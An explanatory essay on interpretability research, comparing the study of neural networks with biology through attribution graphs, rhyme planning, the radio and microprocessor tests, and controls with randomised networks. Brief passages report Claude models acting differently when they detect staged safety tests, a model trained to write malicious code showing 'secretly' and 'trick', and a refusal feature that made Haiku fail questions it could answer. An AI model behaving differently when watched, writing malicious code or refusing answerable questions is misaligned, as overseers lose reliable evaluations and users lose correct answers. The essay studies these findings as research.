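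The conclusion that researchers must "observe the mechanisms" therefore combines two claims. One is that they need experiments, and the evidence supports this well, at least for now. The other is that they need to look inside trained networks and trace their parts. Whether they need to do this depends on what they want to know, and it may be slower for a question about a whole class of networks.

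### Unplanned and unpredictable

It does not follow from the fact that nobody designed a learned system in detail that nobody can predict what it will do, although some people infer this. The If Anyone Builds It note gives the example of a burning log. Nobody can say which splinter will become the first ember to float off to the west, but people know what fire is and can start, control and use it.

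Thompson's circuit illustrates the difference. He heated it with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and found that its behaviour shifted with temperature. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range it was exposed to during its evolution, but began to make small errors outside that range. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but a different member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there. Engineers who later probed the circuit never identified the physical effect that registers the length of a pulse. They found that each pulse resets the whole circuit to a fixed state, so it is very unlikely to malfunction after a long period of normal operation. For someone who wants to use the circuit, knowing this may be more useful than knowing the physical effect.

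A much larger example is the simulation of a minimal cell in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026). It covers a complete cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a close relative of JCVI-syn3.0 with a few more genes, including metabolism, DNA replication, growth and division. According to Particle News, simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days on a supercomputer, and the simulated cells' average division time was within about two minutes of that measured in real cells. Particle News also reports that the researchers treated the products of unknown genes as inert spheres. ScienceBlog adds that nobody knows how this organism separates its two copies of the chromosome, so the researchers pushed them apart with an artificial force.

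The simulation relied on experimental data as well as the genome. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) says that it took many years and large experimental datasets, and Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth. The agreement on timing is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had predicted it from the genome alone. But it shows that researchers can get a cell's overall behaviour about right without understanding all of its parts.

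Some complex systems may have no compact description. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure while ignoring individual atoms, and some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain as compactly. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from as far back as the animal's birth. A network's weights are more like brain cells in this respect. Even so, researchers can predict one coarse quantity, a model's average error, from its size and the amount of data, without examining its internal workings.

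The comparison with biology also offers some hope, since living things once looked impossibly complicated too, and biologists made progress. The If Anyone Builds It note recalls vitalism, the belief that physics and chemistry could never account for life, which Lord Kelvin still defended in 1903. The note argues that people often mistake what is mysterious today for something nobody could ever understand. That is a fair warning, but vitalism is a selective example. People retell its story because it turned out to be wrong, and they seldom mention limits that held, such as the limit on forecasting the weather for a particular day next year. The note also allows that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand after decades of study, even if scientists come to understand intelligence in general.

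Bartha's first test also applies here, because it matters why biologists made progress, and one large reason is common descent. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, and many share the same families of proteins, so a discovery about one species often helps in studying another. Mushegian and colleagues could guess what 16 unknown proteins do only because those proteins have relatives in other organisms. Two networks trained separately from random weights have no common ancestor, so the hope of similar progress in AI depends on their turning out alike anyway.

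In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that signal particular properties of a text, such as being written in the programming language Python, and found many. They also saw close parallels with theories of how brain cells represent what an animal perceives. They believe their examples represent families of neurons that exist in all large language models, but all seven models came from a single series, with much the same design and the same training text.

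## What have methods modelled on biology found inside networks?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that signal one chosen property of a text. To make an attribution graph, researchers instead start from a single answer and trace back what in the network produced it. Lindsey and colleagues made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method and measure how well it works.

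### From a prompt to a diagram

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and neurons then process the information at each position separately. Superposition makes these neurons hard to interpret individually.

The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's layers of neurons. This network uses 30 million features instead of neurons. Training penalises it for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at any token. To label a feature, someone reads the passages that activate it and judges what they have in common. The "replacement model" is Haiku with its neurons swapped for these features.

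The closest biological counterpart to a transcoder is a stain. Golgi's stain was so useful to nineteenth-century anatomists because it coloured only a few of the nerve cells in a crowded slice of brain. But a stain colours cells that are already there, whereas a transcoder is a new network that imitates the original and may reach the same outputs by a different route. The imitation is also rough. Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

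To close the gap between the replacement and the original model, the researchers rebuild the replacement for each prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns and, at every point, add a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The rebuilt replacement matches the original exactly on that one prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections, which are called error nodes.

With attention held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. A source feature $s$ with activity $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to $t$ is the sum of the contributions:

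$$h_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The sum also includes terms for the prompt's tokens and the error nodes, and $t$ becomes active if $h_t$ passes a threshold. These contributions, drawn as arrows from the prompt to the answer, make up the attribution graph.

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain. It is closer to a recording of a single reflex, because it shows only what was active for one prompt, whereas a wiring diagram shows every connection, active or not. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections that hold for all prompts and found most of them hard to understand. They call these connections a "connectome", the biologists' word for a complete wiring map.

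Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the answer. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows still remain, and the features are often too specific, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Anatomists face a similar choice when they decide where one brain region ends and the next begins, though they can often check their boundaries against cells that look different under the microscope. A later tool, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and labelling.

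The result is still a hypothesis about Haiku, since the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Haiku itself, much as a geneticist knocks out a gene. In some ways this is a better experiment than a gene knockout, because a knockout mouse usually lacks the gene from conception and its body may compensate as it grows, while a researcher can suppress a feature for one prompt and then restore it. But Lindsey and colleagues push features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which goes beyond removing them. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried the intervention at several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, so a success is somewhat less impressive than it looks.

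### Dallas

Haiku could have memorised the capital of the state containing Dallas from a similar sentence, or it could have identified the state first. The graph contains both a two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct one from Dallas to Austin.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model named things that were not capitals. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. Swapping in places that are not American states required a stronger intervention.

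These results are hard to explain unless the model really uses something like "Texas" on the way to its answer. The evidence for the shortcut is weaker. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model, that a transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. This kind of error would tend to hide a real Texas step rather than create a false one, but it might produce a shortcut that Haiku does not have.

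### Rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line, since training rewards a language model for predicting one token at a time. The "rabbit" features also fed into features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".

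Suppressing the features for "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. The new lines did not always make sense. For example, a poem about a chatbot included the line "who tried to be helpful and green".

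"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned-word features in only about half the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed some, or the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does not always plan. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot settle this for Haiku because neither the model nor its transcoder is public, so they have turned to open models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if something inside it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. For example, to choose "an" over "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to represent "accountant" in advance. Of the Qwen-3 models they compared, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest did this reliably. Suppressing its features for the coming noun made it worse at choosing "an". In rhyming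 couplets, though, the models often represented a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words to lead to it.

The evidence from other open models is mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that the coming rhyme is easier to read from a model's activity at the line break as models grow, most steadily in Google's Gemma 3 series. This does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard, because a model may hold information it never uses. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for words rhyming with "night". It is active at the break after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is still to come, but not after the second. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is inactive at both breaks.

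Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the rhyme intervention on four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. It worked almost only at the last token before the rhyme, where it could directly make the model output the word. Jacopin then replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with the corresponding state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. He says these results limit how far the finding extends but don't refute it, which seems right, since the models were far smaller than Haiku. The claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes is still well supported, but it can't yet be extended to language models in general.

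### Sums

The results for addition are clearer, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates the sum at near 92 and another that determines that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the researchers found no sign of that method in the graph.

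The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A researcher who only questioned the model, or tested it on arithmetic, would have had little reason to check citations.

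### Where the graphs fail

These cases all come from the quarter of prompts on which the method succeeded. Error nodes are one of several causes of the failures. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They call this unexplained part of the computation "dark matter".

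The replacement model also diverges from the original when researchers perturb it. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later pointed in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the mismatch grew with each further layer. The graph shows only active features, so it leaves out any feature that mattered because something else had suppressed it. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers have to know what suppressed these features.

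Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if a safety check using the method finds no sign of a dangerous plan, that is only slight evidence that there is none.

The largest gap was in explaining attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", which is true but almost useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another. The graph couldn't explain this because the researchers had copied the attention patterns from the original model.

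Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dealt with part of this in July 2025. An attention head gives each earlier position a score that depends on the state of the network there and at the current position. If both states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, a_j \, \left(v_i^\top W v_j\right) + \dots$$

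Here $i$ runs over the features at the current position and $j$ over those at the earlier one. Each $a$ is a feature's activity, each $v$ is a feature's direction in the network's internal space, and $W$ is the head's table of weights. The dots stand for bias and error terms.

In the Sally example, some heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt because it followed a title. At the second "Aunt", other heads searched for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features within those heads, the model gave some other name common for aunts. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. Geneticists know this problem, since knocking out a gene may have no visible effect if another gene can perform the same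 function.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the new tools to investigate a drop in Haiku's accuracy. Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, it got only 48.1% right, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to a refusal feature that kept attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. They presented this as an early result, of the kind a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

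Attention remains only partly explained. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one word because something reduced its attention to the others. Researchers still have to search for such effects by hand.

### Is the stain necessary?

Several researchers now doubt the assumption behind all this work, that neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from a model's own neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from learned features. If so, researchers can trace a circuit in the original network without worrying whether an imitation works the same way.

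Cammarata worked on *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he now thinks the *Zoom In* team misread their evidence for superposition. He thinks a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs usually started with one and extended it to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of the units he counted have one main job and that 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

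Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one defines "one job". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, also reports that neurons are easier to describe and predict than researchers had thought. Even if these figures hold up, they count parts and don't explain how the parts work together, just as a biologist may know what nearly every protein in a cell does and still not know what determines when the cell divides.

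### Unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a different kind of tool, which does not try to trace a whole computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the "Jacobian lens", which lists the words that a model's internal state at a given layer makes it more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the state $h_\ell$ at one token would alter the final layer's state $h_{\text{final}}$ at that token and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

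$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The averaging emphasises what the model is generally disposed to say over what it needs for one particular sentence. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the question nor the answer. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected that the scenario was staged. Removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the test had not revealed. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

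When these representations are suppressed, a model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The researchers compare them to the "global workspace", which, in one theory of the brain, is a small store of information that many otherwise separate processes can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities. The two are more alike in function than in structure, because the brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token.

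The lens covers only a small part of what goes on in a model, because most features lie outside the workspace. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the basic version can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) describe an improved version that discards some of the noisiest data and more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

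### Has the share grown?

The figure of a quarter was the researchers' own estimate of how often a graph taught them something. Later studies do not repeat the estimate but report other results, such as how many neurons someone can describe or how much accuracy an intervention restores. Researchers can now explain a wider range of behaviour, including some answers, like "Sally", that they could not explain with the first graphs, but it is not known whether they can explain a larger share of it.

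Anthropic's team has stopped treating a complete account as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety at once or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so it has more hidden computation to explain than Haiku did.

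## Would these methods find the truth in a system we already understand?

Researchers can test what an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts, but they have no known correct account of how the model works to check the graph against. They can, however, try a method on a system people already understand and see what it finds.

### The radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) proposed such a test for his own field. He studied how cells kill themselves, a subject on which biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year. They had published more than 23,000 on a single protein, p53, yet its function seemed to him only more mysterious. He suspected a flaw in how biologists work, and he remembered his school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. He chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred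 components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

Lazebnik only imagined the experiment. His biologists know nothing about the radio except that it should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles and look for the damage in those that malfunction. Someone finds a wire whose removal stops the music. It leads to a long metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that the radio needs, and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. The two sides argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The biologists' observations are all correct, but an engineer would presumably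 recognise the two objects as aerials and the switch as a band selector.

In the end they have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. With it they can repair a radio with a burnt component, which looks and smells different from a good one. But the radio also has tunable components, and if several are out of tune, their appearance and wiring won't show it.

Lazebnik blamed the biologists' language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the values that matter, so another engineer can calculate with it and can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. Biologists drew arrows between proteins and avoided clear predictions. He wanted biology students to learn a formal, quantitative language as engineers do. (The diagram for his own radio had gone missing, which he gave as part of the reason it was still broken.)

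This diagnosis only partly fits neural networks. Their weights are all tunable components, but researchers already have an exact quantitative description of them. Researchers still lack the other advantage of the engineer's language, a vocabulary of modules that everybody recognises, and are trying to supply one with features and circuits.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a test of this kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a 1970s processor whose design powered the Apple I computer and an Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, are connected. A computer can use this wiring diagram to simulate the chip well enough to run the original games.

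Jonas and Kording treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

To imitate a brain lesion, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system got as far as drawing the game's first picture. All three games still started after 1,565 of these lesions, and none started after 1,560. Another 200 lesions stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

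No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, though it would be natural to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A game is a list of instructions, and a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs presumably belongs to a circuit that the other two games do not use before their first picture. Jonas and Kording thought such findings unlikely to carry over to other games. The measurement is correct, since *Donkey Kong* does fail without that transistor, but it is a mistake to conclude that the transistor is *for* *Donkey Kong*. Repeating the experiment would not expose the mistake, because the simulation gives the same result every time.

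Their other methods also produced results that looked like neuroscience. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them is directly involved in setting it. The chip's activity, averaged over a region, showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. A method for summarising all the transistors' activity in six patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both are important to the chip, but someone who knew about them would still be far from understanding how a processor works.

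Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip ran, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers can do something like this with a language model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they gave Haiku sums. The addition feature they found also appeared in journal citations, much as several games use the same adder, and somebody who had studied only citations might have named the feature after citations.

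Jonas and Kording advised caution in generalising to brains from a chip that a small team designed in a few years. The chip also responds to damage differently from a neural network. Almost half its transistors are indispensable to all three games, while Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed more than 85% of a network's weights with little loss of performance. Removing part of a network will therefore often have no visible effect, even if that part was doing something.

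### Trying the tools on networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argued that these networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor, because they share more of a brain's basic properties. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay considered an advantage because researchers who already know the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing.

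She had no known answers to check results against, so she ranked them by whether people could interpret them and test them. A result that nobody can interpret ranks lowest, followed by one that gives some intuition but suggests no experiment, one that suggests an experiment, and finally one whose experiment comes out as predicted. She imagined a network that reads handwritten digits from images with added noise. Suppose a statistical method separates the network's activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should help the network read the digits better.

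Lindsay made a proposal and reported no new tests. She also asked researchers to choose the tests beforehand and publish the failures, since a researcher can find a story in almost any complex system. She quoted the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as "the pleasure of misunderstanding".

Neuroscientists had long looked for cells that respond strongly to one kind of thing and assumed that those cells matter most. This assumption had already done badly on artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed neurons from image-recognition networks. A neuron's preference for one class of image had little to do with how far overall accuracy fell when it was removed. A later experiment measured the largest fall in accuracy for any single class, which correlated only weakly with selectivity (about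 0.22 in size). Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. A test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty will give about fifty false alarms in a thousand spots.

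*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. The paper gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some components of the model's activity correlated with whether the review was favourable. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, could also tell favourable from unfavourable reviews to some extent.

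The usual correction for multiple tests should remove the chance correlations, but it helps less with a probe, which may succeed for a reason other than luck. A network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can presumably learn which numbers go with "dreadful". To find out what the network has learned, a researcher has to compare the probe results from the trained network with those from a randomised copy, rather than with guessing. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this comparison, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker.

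The problem is older than language models. A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. According to the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some of these maps still looked plausible after the network's weights had been randomised. A map that traces a bird's outline looks sensible whether or not the network has learned to recognise birds.

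Sparse autoencoders face the same test. Researchers train one to reconstruct the activity at some point in a model by combining a few patterns at a time from a large set, and treat those patterns as features. The transcoders used to build attribution graphs are similar. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights to autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described what activated each of 100 sampled features per autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature.

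In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially for larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word in a trained model's input with new random numbers every time it appeared.

The features themselves were different, though. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", both for coaches at a tennis club and for a pair of Asics shoes. It is easy to describe, but it follows the spelling and not the meaning. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

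$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature for a single token has $H = 0$, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has $H = 3$. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random models it did not. Heap and colleagues accordingly concluded that the scores were inadequate, and not that autoencoders find nothing real.

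The comparison with the dead salmon is therefore slightly unfair. The salmon couldn't process the photographs, but a random network does process the words it receives, and an autoencoder may describe that simple processing correctly. The control identifies findings that don't depend on training, but those findings could still be true.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, went back to the idea of a problem with a known answer. They invented 3,200 features, each a direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and produced artificial "activity" by adding up about twenty at a time:

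$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i \, c_i \, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a feature, $b_i$ is 1 if it is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design found 3 of the 3,200.

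An autoencoder can rebuild the data well from the wrong features because many sets of directions add up to nearly the same total, just as 12 is both 7 + 5 and 9 + 3. The artificial data were constructed as sums of separate features, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model whose activity is not such a sum. But constructing the data this way should have made the task easier.

They then used real models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones in which they had fixed some components at random values.

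| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding particular concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn to some extent. In one version, each pattern could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, and the other components trained normally. But if the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's own features, the gap should have been much larger.

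The last row matters most for the findings about Haiku, because intervention was the best evidence for them. Korznikov and colleagues could edit a model about equally well with a partly random set of features. A successful edit therefore shows that the model uses the information, but not that the researcher has divided it up as the model does. In the Dallas example, too, the change from Austin to Sacramento is only weak evidence that the Texas features are natural units.

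### More than one right answer

An explanation is "identifiable" if it is the only one that fits the observations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways explanations of networks fail to be identifiable.

Sometimes researchers have too few observations, or the wrong kind. For instance, a researcher who saw only the answers of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks could have explained any of them by either method.

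Some networks contain more than one mechanism that can produce the same behaviour on its own. Suppose two circuits each detect a question about geography, and the network answers if either is active. A researcher who keeps only the first finds that the network still answers, and may report a complete explanation. Another researcher gets the same result with the second. Someone who removes one circuit at a time sees no change, and may decide that neither matters. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

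Researchers disagree about how much this matters. It is a serious setback if the aim of interpretability is to discover the one true algorithm in a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more practical view and treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. On this view, researchers should state which questions the stand-in has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then compare it with alternatives such as a randomised or half-trained network. Two different stand-ins can then both be good. This works well for questions that researchers can check. But two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree about a new one, and safety work is often concerned with new inputs.

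### What complete access cures

Neural networks may be easier to study than organisms. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, call generative models "the easiest complex system to study", with good reason. Researchers can record a model's entire state at every step, and they know the exact rule that produces the next state. They can repeat an experiment exactly, apart from small variations in some fast computations, which they can remove by running the model more slowly. They can damage a copy and keep the original, and measuring the model does not disturb it.

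Holtzman and colleagues point out that researchers lose most of these advantages when they use a model through a company's online service instead of having the weights, since the company may change the model at any time, sometimes in response to the researchers' own tests. The lack of an observer effect also has a limit, because a model responds identically only to identical inputs, and test inputs often differ from ordinary ones. During some staged safety tests, Anthropic's Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake".

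Barrett and colleagues noted in 2018 that networks stayed opaque despite complete access, and concluded that neuroscientists need better instruments but that instruments alone will not be enough. The chip is even stronger evidence for this, because Jonas and Kording had complete access to a far simpler machine. Holtzman and colleagues largely agree. They write that even if every company released its models, researchers still could not explain how a model writes a short story, because nobody can yet explain how anything writes one.

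Access does prevent errors that come from missing or noisy data, because researchers can record every part of a network with public weights. It also makes chance findings easy to catch, since researchers can run thousands of new inputs and create their own version of the dead salmon control by randomising the weights. Biologists have no equivalent control, because they can't get a mouse with normal anatomy and a scrambled brain. But the control only helps researchers who run it, so Heap and colleagues want it to be routine.

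Backup mechanisms are harder to detect. A researcher can remove two parts together to see whether one compensates for the loss of the other, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion triples, and the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder form about 450 trillion pairs. Researchers therefore need a theory, or at least a good guess, about which combinations to try.

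Researchers with full access to a network can still divide it into the wrong parts or give a part the wrong name. Korznikov and colleagues could read every weight in Gemma, and their partly random features still scored almost as well as the trained ones. Researchers can easily refute a wrong name, for example by checking whether an "addition" feature is also active in citations, but only if they think of the right test. Jonas and Kording knew that no transistors are specific to Donkey Kong because they already knew that processors contain adders.

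## Do findings about one model carry over to another?

Biologists can learn about people from yeast because people and yeast are related. In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse put human genes into yeast cells that had a defect in a gene that controls cell division. One of these, the human version of the defective gene, restored division. Both species had inherited the gene from a common ancestor that lived roughly a billion years ago.

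Two networks that start from separate random weights have no such ancestor. If they turn out alike, the likely reasons are similar data, objectives and architectures. The biological counterpart is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Octopuses and people, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in the octopus eye they run behind. Someone who knew only human eyes could have guessed that the octopus eye has a lens, but would have been wrong about where its nerve fibres run.

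Some models do share descent. Developers often make several versions of a model by training one set of weights further in different ways, so a finding about one version is more likely to hold for the others than for another company's model.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, apply convergent evolution to models and people. They regard training as a very fast kind of evolution and the architecture as a "digital genome", and they suggest that models arrive at something like human grammar because it is an efficient way to predict text. If so, they argue, a trained model should quickly pick up a human language it has never seen, but struggle with an invented one that breaks the rules human languages have in common. The weak point is that language models learn from human text, so they may have grammar because their examples do, whereas dolphins did not learn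 echolocation from bats. Similarities between any two language models raise the same doubt, since their makers collect much of the same text from the internet.

### The same parts in different networks

Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020 after finding curve detectors in four image networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four also had neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns. The recurrence of these neurons is more impressive than that of the curve detectors, because hardly anyone would have thought to look for them. Some of the same features also formed in networks trained to recognise places rather than objects.

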